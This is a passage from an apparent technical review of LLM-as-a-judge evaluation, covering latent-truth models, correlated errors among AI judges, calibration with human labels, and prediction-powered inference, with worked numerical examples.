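| Other evidence explains the old standard's errors | Often | Only for slips and missed facts |
| The new measure works where nobody can compare it with the old one | Only if someone can verify answers | Hard to establish without asking people |

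The case for replacing human labels can be strong when the labels are factual. Whether a source text supports a claim doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, and rechecking can show why a label was wrong, as it did with the sentence about Clinton. Hosking and colleagues' results also explain some human errors.

Agreement among several AI judges may not be independent confirmation, because they may have learned from the same texts and ratings. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) points out that judges trained on human evaluations inherit the biases in those evaluations. If such a judge learned to prefer assertive answers from people's ratings, its agreement with people doesn't confirm that those answers are better.

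The judges in *No Free Labels* failed the last condition. Jalloh (2024), in *Calibrating The Theory of Model Mediated Measurement*, discusses the same worry about physical instruments with a wider range than the ones they replace. A new instrument may agree with the old one wherever scientists can compare them, yet have a systematic error outside that range. Likewise, a judge's agreement with experts on questions it can answer gives little assurance about questions it can't. Developers can therefore let a judge overrule ordinary raters on the kinds of factual question where audits have shown it to be more accurate, but should keep checking it against verified answers as the questions get harder.

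Labels that record what a particular person likes fail the first condition. A thermometer can show that a room is at 21°C, but not that someone who feels cold is mistaken about feeling cold. Similarly, an AI judge can't show that a rater who prefers one poem to another is mistaken about that preference. It can still expose an inconsistency. If a rater chooses whichever poem comes first, the labels contradict each other when the order is swapped, as the two hands do. The thermoscope can resolve the contradiction about the water, but the rater may have no settled preference between the poems for a judge to discover, and only the rater can form one.

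A judge that predicts what most people prefer comes closer to meeting the conditions, because a new survey can show whether it was right. But the survey consists of human labels, so human labels remain the standard even if the judge is cheaper and more consistent than any one person.

Some broader human qualities may also have no single definition. *Measure Development and the Hermeneutic Task* argues that scientists can standardise the meaning of temperature but not that of quality of life. "Helpful" seems closer to quality of life, since it means different things to a patient, a programmer and a child. Repeated correction may then settle on a poor definition. Thompson (2023) argues in *Path-Dependence in Measurement* that existing questionnaires about racial discrimination focus more on treatment by individuals than by institutions, and that they can prevent researchers from developing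 scales that would be better for some purposes. Preference labels could have a similar effect. If early raters rewarded confident answers and developers kept only the judges that agreed with them, a judge that gave more weight to accuracy would look faulty.

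## Estimating reliability against a latent truth

Checking disputed items against outside evidence is slow, and some items have no such evidence. Latent-truth models seem to avoid this problem because they estimate the accuracy of both people and AI judges from the labels alone. Researchers could then find out whether an AI judge is more accurate than people without assuming that the people are right.

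### The premises and their origin in medicine

The argument needs three premises:

1. Each item has one true label.
2. People and judges both make mistakes, each at their own steady rate.
3. Given the true label, the raters' mistakes are independent. Knowing that one rater got an item wrong doesn't make it more likely that another did.

If these premises hold, raters agree more often than chance only because they are all responding to the truth. A rater who agrees more with the others is therefore more accurate.

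The method comes from medicine, where Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, studied errors in patient records. They showed how to estimate each observer's error rates when nobody knows the patient's true response. Their algorithm starts with a rough guess at the true labels, such as the majority answer for each item. It calculates how often each observer would have been wrong if that guess were right, then revises the guess by giving more weight to the observers who seem reliable. It repeats these steps until the estimates settle. Dawid and Skene call this a "slow but sure" way to find the best-fitting error rates, but those rates are correct only if the model's assumptions hold.

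Checking a new medical test against a standard test that also makes mistakes raises the same problem as checking an AI judge against human labels. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the error rates of diagnostic tests*, proposed giving both tests to the same people in two populations with different rates of disease. In each population, the two results can be both positive, both negative or split in either direction. Those four frequencies add up to 100%, so each population provides three independent figures, for a total of six. There are also six unknowns: a false-positive rate and a false-negative rate for each test, and the share of ill people in each population.

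*Diagnosing diagnostic tests* (2005) lists the assumptions behind this approach, including that the tests make independent errors and are equally accurate in every population. Researchers could apply the approach to one person and one AI judge who both label replies from two chatbots, one often unsafe and one rarely unsafe. But the safer chatbot's remaining failures may be subtler, in which case each labeler's accuracy would differ between the two sets of replies.

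### How agreement reveals accuracy

In the simplest case, there are two possible labels, each is correct half the time, and no rater is more likely to err on one than on the other. Two raters with accuracies a₁ and a₂ agree when both are right or both are wrong:

P(agree) = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

Write e for twice a rater's accuracy minus one, so that e is 0 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who is always right. Write c for twice a pair's agreement rate minus one. Substituting a = (1 + e)/2 into the formula gives P(agree) = (1 + e₁e₂)/2, and therefore

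c₁₂ = e₁e₂

Two raters give one equation with two unknowns, which isn't enough. Three raters give three equations with three unknowns, and the solution for any one rater is

e₁² = c₁₂c₁₃ / c₂₃

Suppose two people agree with each other on 68% of items and a judge agrees with each of them on 74%. Then c is 0.36 for the two people and 0.48 for each person-judge pair. For each person, e² is 0.36 × 0.48 / 0.48 = 0.36, so e is 0.6 and the person is 80% accurate. The judge's e is 0.48 / 0.6 = 0.8, so the judge is 90% accurate.

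Pooling can't explain this result, because the 74% is the judge's agreement with individual people. If the premises hold and two people are equally accurate, a judge that agrees with each of them more often than they agree with each other must be more accurate than either.

The equations have a second solution, in which the people are 20% accurate and the judge is 10% accurate. Raters who are nearly always wrong about a yes-or-no question agree with each other just as often as raters who are nearly always right. Researchers therefore have to assume that the raters do better than chance.

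### When two judges share their mistakes

Suppose two AI judges agree with each other on 95% of items, and each agrees with one person on 70%. Then c is 0.90 between the judges and 0.40 between each judge and the person. For the judges, e² is 0.90, so e is about 0.95 and each judge is about 97% accurate. The person's e is about 0.42, so the person is only about 71% accurate. Based on these estimates, a developer might stop paying for that person's labels.

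However, the same data fit a person who is 90% accurate and two judges who are each only 75% accurate but share most of their mistakes. Suppose both judges are right on 72.5% of items, both are wrong on 22.5%, and they disagree on the other 5%, so they agree on 95%. If the person's mistakes are independent of the judges', the person and either judge are both right on 67.5% of items (0.9 × 0.75) and both wrong on 2.5% (0.1 × 0.25), so they agree on 70%.

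With three raters and two labels, the three agreement rates determine how often every pattern of answers occurs. All three raters agree on (0.95 + 0.70 + 0.70 − 1) / 2 = 67.5% of items, and the other frequencies follow by subtraction. Because the two labels are equally common and errors are symmetric, each pattern splits evenly between its two versions, such as three votes for A and three votes for B. Both explanations therefore predict the same frequency for all eight possible patterns. They differ only in which answers are correct:

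| Pattern of answers | Frequency | Majority is right if the judges err independently | Majority is right if the judges share mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 67.5% | Almost 100% | 96.7% |
| Both judges against the person | 27.5% | 99.8% | 26.4% |
| The person and one judge against the other judge | 5.0% | 71.1% | 90.0% |

When both AI judges disagree with the human labeller, the judges are almost certainly right if their errors are independent, but wrong about three-quarters of the time if they share mistakes. Labelling a million more items would measure the rates of agreement more precisely, but it would not show which of these cases holds.

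With a second person, researchers can tell that some raters share mistakes, but not whether those raters are the people or the judges. Suppose the second person is also 90% accurate and makes independent mistakes. The two people would then agree on 82% of items. If the people were only 71% accurate and all four raters made independent mistakes, the people would agree on just 59%, so agreement of 82% would show that some raters share mistakes. But the same labels would also fit judges who are 97% accurate and err independently, alongside two people who are 71% accurate and share most of their mistakes. Each pattern of answers would again have the same frequency under both explanations.

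*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) proves a similar result for two language models that assess pairs of opposite claims. If both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, their answers look like two correct answers. Without further assumptions, no amount of unlabelled data is enough to measure how often this happens.

Some shared mistakes can be detected without knowing the correct answers. The number 61 can't be both smaller and larger than 72, so a model that accepts both claims has contradicted itself. Suppose two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 such pairs, and in six of those pairs they both accept the true claim as well. Researchers can identify the six from the contradictions, but the other four look like correct agreement. Counting the contradictions therefore gives a minimum for the rate of shared error.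 Gorbett and colleagues point out that this minimum is least useful for consistent models, which rarely contradict themselves even when they are wrong.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

Researchers can measure correlated errors only on items with known answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured them in two large sets of multiple-choice results. In the first, which covered 71 models and about 14,000 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In the second, which covered 349 models and about 12,000 questions, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

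Some of this agreement probably comes from tempting wrong answers, which could mislead people too. An error in the answer key would also make two correct models look as if they shared a mistake. But models from the same company or with the same basic design shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and a Writer model with no publicly stated connection gave the same answer on more than 99.8% of the questions that both got wrong.

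Kim and colleagues also used some of the models as judges of the others. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. It underrated more accurate models, because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had answered incorrectly itself.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same link between accuracy and shared mistakes. Their measure works like Cohen's kappa, but it defines chance agreement as the agreement expected between two independent models with the same accuracies as the pair being compared. They divided 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with others in its band from different developers. Mistakes were more alike in the more accurate bands, and differences in question difficulty explained little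 of the trend.

Judges in the same study favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct, and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. Yet Llama was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). Across nine judges, similarity still predicted higher scores after the researchers controlled for accuracy, but Goel and colleagues say they can't show that similarity causes the higher scores.

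Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what correlated errors do to a panel. Nine judges from seven model families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The reference label for each of 1,000 items was the majority answer of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. For k judges with an average error correlation φ, the number of independent votes that would be equally informative is

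effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

For this panel, the result is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. Adding judges with the same correlation could not raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel's majority vote was right on 72% of items, but Kohli calculated that nine independent judges with the same individual accuracies would have reached about 94%. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. The judges also shared a bias toward "contradiction", which made up about half of the wrong answers on the 51 items that every judge got wrong. Asking the judges to reason step by step before answering made their errors more correlated.

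Part of the correlation could come from items that are hard for everyone. Suppose three raters are always right on the easy half of the items and right 60% of the time on the hard half, with independent mistakes on each item. Each is 80% accurate overall, and any two agree on 76% of items. The simple latent-truth model would estimate their accuracy at 86%, because it counts their joint success on easy items as greater skill. Kohli checked this by using disagreement among the 100 people to measure difficulty. Sorting the items into three difficulty levels explained only about 7% of the panel's shortfall, and using ten levels explained 13.5%.

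Measuring errors against a human majority assumes that the majority is right. If all nine judges correctly answered a question that most people got wrong, Kohli's method would count their answers as a shared mistake. This can't fully explain the judges' shared mistakes, because they also had only about two effective votes on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with fixed correct choices.

The comparison with people is less secure. Kohli estimated that ten human labels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, about twice the figure for the nine judges. But a mistake shared by most people can't count as an error when the majority defines the truth. Kohli also drew the ten labels at random from each item's pooled answers, which hides any tendency of particular people to make the same mistakes. People may well be more independent than language models, but this method would exaggerate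 the difference.

### What a moderate correlation does to the estimates

The two judges who shared most of their mistakes in the earlier example had an error correlation of 0.87, far higher than the average that Kohli measured. A weaker correlation can still mislead the latent-truth model. If two raters are wrong on shares p₁ and p₂ of items and their errors have correlation ρ, they are both wrong on a share

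p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose each judge is 75% accurate, the person is 90% accurate, and the judges' errors have Kohli's average correlation of 0.391. Both judges are then wrong on 13.6% of items, compared with 6.25% if their errors were independent, and they agree on about 77%. The latent-truth model would estimate that the judges are 87% accurate and the person 77%, so it would still wrongly rank the judges above the person.

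Choosing judges from different companies helps only a little. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models from five families on true and false claims. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read each model's assessment of a claim from its internal activity. With one type of probe, the average error correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but the share of false claims that both probes accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the share was slightly higher across families than within them. The effect is small because, as the formula shows, two raters who make many mistakes will both be wrong on some items even if their errors are uncorrelated, so accuracy matters as well as diversity.

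Dawid and Skene's method did little to correct the panel in Kohli's experiments. On the main data set, it lowered accuracy from 72.0% to 70.7%, and its best result elsewhere was a rise from 88.7% to 89.5%. Gorbett and colleagues used the method to estimate an upper limit on the rate of shared error between pairs of models. On film reviews, the actual rate exceeded the estimated limit in 51 of 78 pairs because the method had treated shared mistakes as correct answers.

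### Allowing for shared causes

Some newer models drop the assumption of independence and try to estimate what the judges have in common. Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, assume that judges' scores depend both on the quality of an answer and on hidden confounders, which are other features that sway many judges at once, such as length. Their method has four steps:

1. It measures how the judges' scores vary together across items and calculates the inverse of their covariance matrix.
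2. It splits this matrix into S − L. The matrix S has few non-zero entries and records direct links between particular judges, while L records hidden causes that affect many judges.
3. It extracts the separate hidden causes and decides which one is quality.
4. It estimates each answer's quality from the judges' scores, according to how strongly each judge responds to that cause.

CARE-Tensor, a version for yes-or-no labels and preferences, sorts the judges into three groups whose remaining errors are roughly independent, then analyzes how the three groups' scores vary together. It extends the three-rater calculation by replacing single raters with groups and adding a second latent variable for the confounder. CARE-SVD, the version designed for numerical scores, uses only the relationships between pairs of judges.

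Zhao and colleagues tested CARE on 12 data sets with 11 to 20 small judges each. It had the lowest error on all six sets of numerical scores, up to 26.8% below that of majority voting. The table shows how often each method matched the reference label on the other six.

| Data set | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | CARE-SVD | CARE-Tensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena preferences | 51.7% | 54.6% | 58.0% | 56.4% |
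| Toxic comments | 69.1% | 73.5% | 77.8% | 74.9% |
| PKU: better answer | 70.1% | 55.1% | 69.1% | 77.9% |
| PKU: safer answer | 69.8% | 54.8% | 69.0% | 73.1% |
| SHP preferences | 62.6% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 69.5% |
| Preferred summaries | 60.0% | 70.5% | 69.5% | 81.4% |

CARE-Tensor beat both majority voting and Dawid and Skene's method on all six data sets. CARE-SVD did worse than majority voting on three, and researchers without trusted labels might not know which version to choose. Dawid and Skene's method fell about 15 points below majority voting on the two PKU sets. Allowing for shared causes can therefore help a great deal, at least with small judges. The results don't show that the combined judges are more accurate than people, because human labels were the reference for data sets such as Chatbot Arena.

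CARE can separate several hidden causes of the judges' scores, but the mathematics doesn't identify which one is quality. By default, CARE assumes that quality is the cause with the strongest shared effect on the scores. If length affected the scores more than quality did, CARE could mistake length for quality and treat quality as the bias. In a collection of peer reviews, one of the confounders it found was associated with length (correlation 0.49), but the researchers could interpret it only by comparing it with features they had measured separately. Where the default assumption is doubtful, they suggest using a small set of human ratings to identify quality. CARE then needs fewer human labels but still relies on them to establish what the judges should be measuring.

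Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, define their latent variable more modestly, as the panel's underlying consensus rather than the correct answer. They warn that judges with similar training may agree for the same wrong reason. Across five benchmarks, the majority vote of their judges was wrong on 19% to 37% of items.

Their method gives each decision a risk score based on how uncertain the judges are, how well each judge's answer fits the others', and, where possible, how much the answers change when researchers reorder the options or alter the instructions. On a benchmark of exam questions, the half of decisions with the lowest risk scores had an error rate of 6%, compared with 23% overall. Unlabelled answers can therefore help researchers choose which items to recheck, even though they can't show which answers are correct.

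### Judges as arbiters between human studies

In *Using LLM Judgements for Sanity Checking Results and Reproducibility of Human Evaluations*, Huidrom and Belz (2025) used agreement among AI judges to decide between groups of human evaluators. They took three published human evaluations, each repeated by two other teams. In every case, one repetition closely matched the original and the other contradicted it. They gave panels of language models the same task and compared the average scores for each text-writing system.

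The panels agreed with one another, with the original study and with the repetition that matched it. For summaries of meetings, the nine panels' scores correlated at 0.89 to 0.97 with the original study and close to zero with the contradictory repetition. For summaries of basketball games, their coherence scores correlated at 0.96 or higher with the original study and at about −0.6 with the contradictory repetition. The results for grammar were less clear. Huidrom and Belz argue that the contradictory repetition is probably wrong, because otherwise all the other evaluations would have to be wrong.

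This argument depends on the panels being independent, and they were far from it. The nine panels for meeting summaries were each made up of four models from the same pool of six, so any two panels had at least two models in common. Their agreement is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among nine judges with nothing in common would be.

The high correlations also depend heavily on one easy comparison, between human-written meeting summaries and those of six machine systems. Every panel scored the human-written summaries well above the rest. Without them, the correlations between the panels and the original study fall to between roughly 0.2 and 0.6, while the two matching human studies still correlate at about 0.88. The fact-checking study compared only three systems, so a high correlation could easily arise by chance. Most of the evidence against the contradictory studies therefore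 comes from the agreement between the other two human studies, though the judges add some support, mainly on the obvious cases.

The contradictory studies do have features that suggest mistakes. In the meeting study, human-written summaries scored lower than those of two machine systems, and Huidrom and Belz suspect that a coding error broke the link between summaries and scores. In the basketball study, a simple template system ranked first on every criterion, although it came last in the original study and in the other repetition. Huidrom and Belz suggest that someone may have accidentally reversed the scores' signs. Checking the data and code could confirm either suspicion. Disagreement between AI judges and a human study is a good reason to check them, but not a substitute for doing so.

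Huidrom and Belz go further and conclude that researchers can rely on agreeing judges in this situation without validating them for each new task. The evidence on correlated errors makes that unsafe. If all the judges preferred assertive summaries and one group of people had checked the facts more carefully than the others, researchers could see the same pattern and discard the best study.

### Which premise fails for which label

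Factual questions usually do have a single true label, but the assumption that judges err independently often fails, because language models tend to get the same items wrong. A latent-truth model can then overrate the judges whose mistakes are most similar. Researchers need some trusted labels to find out how often the judges are wrong on the same items.

When raters apply a written rule, each case the rule covers has a true label. Their errors can be correlated here too, because an unclear sentence in the instructions may mislead many raters in the same way. A rater's error rate may also not be constant, since a rater may apply the rule well to simple cases and badly to complicated ones. If the rule allows two answers for a case, that case has no single true label to estimate.

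The assumption of a shared true label fails when labels record personal preferences. Suppose three readers compare many pairs of poems. Two have similar tastes and agree on 90% of the pairs, while the third agrees with each of them on 60%. Even if all three reported their own tastes perfectly, the latent-truth formula would give an accuracy of about 95% for the first two and about 61% for the third, because it measures how typical each reader's taste is.

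The same calculation can be useful if researchers want to know what most people prefer. If, in every pair of poems, 60% of readers prefer the same one, the formula correctly estimates that each reader is 60% accurate about the majority's preference and that a judge that always predicts the majority is 100% accurate. But real majorities vary in size, which distorts the estimates in the same way as a mixture of easy and hard items. The panel also has to represent the population, or the model will use the panel's own preferences as the truth.

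Informed preferences create the most serious problem for the assumption that labelers err independently. People who lack the same fact tend to make the same mistake, and a judge trained on their choices may learn to repeat it. If three parents and such a judge all prefer a friendly answer that recommends an overdose, while a pharmacist prefers the correct answer, the latent-truth model will count the pharmacist's label as the error.

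## What a calibration sample of human labels can correct

Latent-truth models cannot distinguish shared mistakes from correct answers without some trusted labels. One solution is to have an AI judge label every output and people label a small subset, called a calibration sample. Researchers use the items with both labels to estimate the judge's errors and correct the overall score accordingly. The judge supplies most of the labels, but an error still means a disagreement with the human label.

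### Why high agreement is not enough

A judge that agrees with the trusted labels 85% of the time can still give a model a score that is 15 points too high or too low. The judge and the labels differ on 15 of every 100 outputs. The score is 15 points too high if all 15 are bad outputs that the judge approves, and 15 points too low if all 15 are good outputs that it rejects. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove the general result that agreement of r allows a bias of up to 1 − r in either direction.

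The bias can also differ between models. Suppose 60% of one model's outputs and 80% of another's are good. A judge that agrees with human labels 85% of the time on both could score the first at 75% and the second at 65%, which puts the worse model ahead. Agreement of 85% guarantees the right order only if the models' true scores differ by more than 30 points. Leading models often differ by a few points, so guaranteeing the right order would require agreement above 99%.

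These are worst cases, but milder versions occur in practice. When Dorner and colleagues replaced the answer key on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with Llama 3 70B's answers, the order of the top ten models changed a lot, even though Llama answered 79% of the questions correctly. A model loses a point whenever it answers correctly and the judge is wrong, so the best models can lose the most points.

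### Correcting a score for the judge's error rates

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct the score with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. It uses two properties of the judge. Sensitivity, q₁, is the share of good outputs that the judge accepts, and specificity, q₀, is the share of bad outputs that it rejects. If p̂ is the share of all outputs that the judge accepts, the corrected score is

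θ̂ = (p̂ + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 accepts 72% of a model's outputs, the corrected score is (0.72 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.7 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.42 / 0.6, or 70%. To check this, if 70 of 100 outputs are good, the judge accepts 63 of them and 9 of the 30 bad ones, or 72 in total.

The raw score is close to the truth here only because the two kinds of error nearly cancel out. The same judge would give 54% to a model whose true score is 40% and 84% to one whose true score is 90%, shrinking a 50-point gap to 30. It overrates every model whose true score is below 75% and underrates every model above that.

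Lee and colleagues tested the correction on Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and users' votes as the truth. They used a tenth of the votes for calibration and estimated the win rates of six models. The raw scores were biased for all six, and the correction brought the average bias close to zero. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true win rate at least 95% of the time, but at 18 to 27 points wide, they were too wide to separate models of similar quality.

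### Prediction-powered inference

Researchers can also correct the score without estimating the two error rates separately. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, takes the judge's average score on a large set of N outputs and adds the average difference between the trusted label and the judge's label on n calibration items:

θ̂ = (1/N) Σ s̃ᵢ + (1/n) Σ (sⱼ − s̃ⱼ)

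Here s is the trusted label and s̃ is the judge's label, each 1 for a good output and 0 for a bad one. If the judge accepts 72% of 10,000 outputs, and accepts 146 of 200 calibration items where people accept 142, the correction is (142 − 146)/200, or −2 percentage points, which again gives a corrected score of 70%.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares the two methods and finds that prediction-powered inference is often, though not always, more precise for the same number of human labels. A tuned version of prediction-powered inference gives the judge less weight when its labels are less informative. For the judge in the example, the published formulas give the margins of error below. They assume that people label 200 randomly chosen outputs and that the judge labels so many that chance hardly affects its average.

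| Method | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone, no judge | ± 6.4 points |
| Correction for the judge's error rates | ± 8.2 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ± 5.5 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | ± 5.0 points |

Correcting for the judge's error rates gives a less precise estimate here than ignoring the judge and averaging the 200 human labels. The tuned method is as precise as averaging 320 human labels without the judge.

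The error-rate correction has an advantage when the calibration sample comes from a different set of outputs. Suppose researchers calibrate the judge on an older model, 40% of whose outputs were good, and then evaluate the model whose true score is 70%. The judge scored the older model 14 points too high, so prediction-powered inference would subtract 14 points from the judge's 72% and report 58%. The error-rate correction would still give 70%, because it depends only on the judge's error rates on good and bad outputs.

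That holds only if the judge has the same error rates on both models' outputs. If a newer model writes more convincing wrong answers, the judge's specificity might fall from 0.7 to 0.5. A new model with a true score of 60% would then have a raw score of 74%, and correcting it with the old error rates would give 73%, above the better model's 70%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore advises researchers not to share one calibration sample across models by default, and to justify it when they do. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating separate error rates for groups such as short and long answers, which requires more labels.

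### How many human labels a judge can save

Dorner and colleagues found a limit on how much an AI judge can add to a random calibration sample when scores are yes-or-no and the correction method is unbiased, meaning right on average. At best, the judge makes the sample as informative as one 1 / (1 − ρ²) times as large, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's labels and the trusted ones. Even unlimited judge labels cannot raise this limit.

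They then proved that ρ² is at most one half when the judge's agreement with the trusted labels is no higher than the evaluated model's own score. The factor is then at most two, so no unbiased correction can save more than half of the trusted labels. For example, if 90% of a model's outputs are good and the judge rejects every bad output and an equal number of good ones, the judge agrees with the trusted labels 90% of the time, the same as the model's score. Here ρ² is about 0.44 and the factor is 1.8, so a developer who needed 1,000 human labels without the judge would still need about 556 with it.

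High agreement doesn't guarantee that a judge will reduce the number of trusted labels needed. If 92% of a model's outputs are good, a judge that accepts 92% of them at random has the right average score and agrees with the trusted labels 85% of the time. But it doesn't reduce the number needed, because its labels contain no information about which outputs are good.

In experiments on MMLU, the possible factor stayed below two, often well below, except when the leading models of 2024 judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge and expert votes as the truth, it came close to two for some models but never reached it. To let the judge express uncertainty, Dorner and colleagues replaced its yes-or-no verdict with the probability that Llama 3.1 405B gave to each answer. This raised the factor for every model, to slightly above two for Llama 3 70B, but it stayed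 below two for the stronger Claude 3.5.

The limit is looser when judging is easier than doing the task. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model it evaluates, perhaps because it can run code or look up a reference answer, could save up to three-quarters of the labels. The limit matters most for new models that are better than any available judge, whose scores are also the ones developers most want to know.

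Even with newer judges, correcting for a judge's error rates can be less precise than estimating quality directly from the same human labels. Lee and colleagues calculated that a judge equally accurate on good and bad outputs must be right more than about 85% of the time for their correction to be more precise, even in the most favourable case, when half the outputs are good. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, although stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark. The Chatbot Arena test treated individual users' votes as the truth, so some of the judges' measured errors may just be differences in taste.

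Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, using questions with fixed answers. Eight models judged one another's answers to MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The error-rate correction needed fewer trusted labels than direct checking for only 6 of the 56 judge-model pairs, even with the labels split optimally between right and wrong answers. On MMMU-Pro, whose questions include images, the correction needed fewer labels for none of the pairs.

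The correction worked best when GPT-5.5 judged Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, where it needed about 31% fewer labels. Claude Sonnet 5 was right about 84% of GPT-5.5's answers, but using it as a judge would have required four times as many labels as checking those answers directly. GPT-5.5 got 81% of the questions right, so a judge could look accurate by accepting nearly every answer. These results are less discouraging for prediction-powered inference. With enough human labels to set its weight reliably, the tuned version should be at least as precise as those labels alone.

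When labels are scarce, researchers can accept some bias in exchange for an estimate that varies less. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate a model's failure rate and the judge's error rates together, but keep the error rates within a plausible range. If a judge caught 18 of the 20 failures in the calibration sample, their method would keep the estimate of its true catch rate between about 78% and 94%. The range narrows with more labels. The method lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with similar methods. A version that grouped outputs by the judge's confidence lowered it by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative, with the largest gains where labels were fewest. But the estimate will be biased if the judge's true rate lies outside the range.

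### When the trusted labels are wrong

All of these methods treat the labels in the calibration sample as correct. Lee and colleagues say so explicitly, and assume that people either agree or have settled their disagreements beforehand. But blind audits of published data sets have shown that people mislabel outputs.

Suppose 70% of a model's outputs are truly good and an AI judge labels every output correctly. The people who label the calibration sample get a random 20% wrong. They accept 80% of the good outputs and 20% of the bad ones, so they mark 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% of outputs as good. Prediction-powered inference treats the eight-point difference between the judge and the people as the judge's error and subtracts it, which changes the correct estimate of 70% to 62%.

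The error-rate correction gives the same answer. Measured against these human labels, the perfect judge appears to have a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 63%, so the formula turns 70% into 62%. A larger calibration sample would narrow the confidence interval around the wrong number. Taking the majority of three people's labels for each item would help if their mistakes were independent, but the result would still be about 66%.

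Random mistakes like these shrink the differences between models but keep their order, while systematic mistakes can reverse it. For example, raters might correctly give 70% to a model that writes plainly, but accept all the good outputs and half of the bad ones from a more assertive model whose true score is 65%. The assertive model would then get 82.5%, and calibrating an accurate judge to these labels would pull it towards the wrong ranking.

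If researchers know how often people are wrong, they can apply the same kind of correction to people. Choi and colleagues give the formula. If people accept a share s_H of good outputs and a share α_H of bad ones, and mark a share r of all outputs as good, the true score is

θ = (r − α_H) / (s_H − α_H)

In the example, this is (0.62 − 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.2), or 70%. But measuring people's error rates requires additional items with more trustworthy labels, such as ones that experts have checked and discussed. Recovering the judge's error rates also requires its mistakes to be independent of people's, an assumption that often fails for language models and may fail here. Choi and colleagues note that the true score generally cannot be determined with one label per output and no such expert check.

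### Choosing what to calibrate against

A calibration sample can therefore recover what its raters would have said if they had labeled all the outputs. Whether that is the right quantity depends on the purpose. In the example, 62% is the right figure for a developer who wants to know how many users will press a thumbs-up button, because hasty clicks count too. Users' votes are also the right standard for a model's win rate on Chatbot Arena, if that means the share of users who vote for it. But a hospital that wants to know how many of a chatbot's dosage recommendations are safe needs the 70% figure, and calibrating against hurried raters would mislead it.

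Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, require economic researchers who use a language model to label texts to decide first what they are measuring and how they would label it if time and money were no constraint. The gold standard is whatever that procedure would produce, and the calibration sample must come from the same procedure. Usually the procedure is careful reading by the researchers or a suitable expert. By this definition, a crowd worker's quick choice isn't a gold standard merely because a person made it.

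Ludwig and colleagues tested calibration on descriptions of bills in the US Congress, which annotators had sorted into 20 policy areas after a full academic quarter of training. The researchers had four language models label the bills using various prompts, then estimated how topics were related to facts such as the sponsor's party. In each trial they drew 5,000 bills and revealed the human labels for 250. Estimates based only on the models' labels were often badly biased. Estimates corrected with the 250 human labels were close to unbiased and, on average, more accurate than estimates from those human labels alone. This is consistent with the limit that Dorner and colleagues proved, which still allows calibration to reduce the number of human labels needed, though by less than half.

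Without a calibration sample, the result can depend on the choice of model and prompt. In a second test, Ludwig and colleagues had five models label financial headlines as good or bad news for a company, then related the labels to the company's later share price. The relationship was positive for some combinations of model and prompt and negative for others. Calibration also makes it harder to get a desired result by trying different prompts, because the corrected results all estimate the same quantity.

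For some concepts, there may be no measurement procedure that researchers would trust, even in principle. They could then define the concept as whatever a particular model outputs, which would make the model right by definition. Ludwig and colleagues advise against this because the concept would change with every new prompt or model. They recommend studying where the model's labels differ from experts' labels to work out what the concept means. This advice also suits vague qualities such as helpfulness, because a precise correction towards a poorly defined label would be of little use.

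### Raters who differ from the users

Even careful raters may not represent a system's users. Suppose 80% of younger people and 50% of older people find a health chatbot's answers helpful. If 80% of the raters are young crowd workers but only 30% of the users are young, 74% of the raters will find the answers helpful, compared with 59% of the users. Ordinary prediction-powered inference would correct the AI judge's estimate towards 74%.

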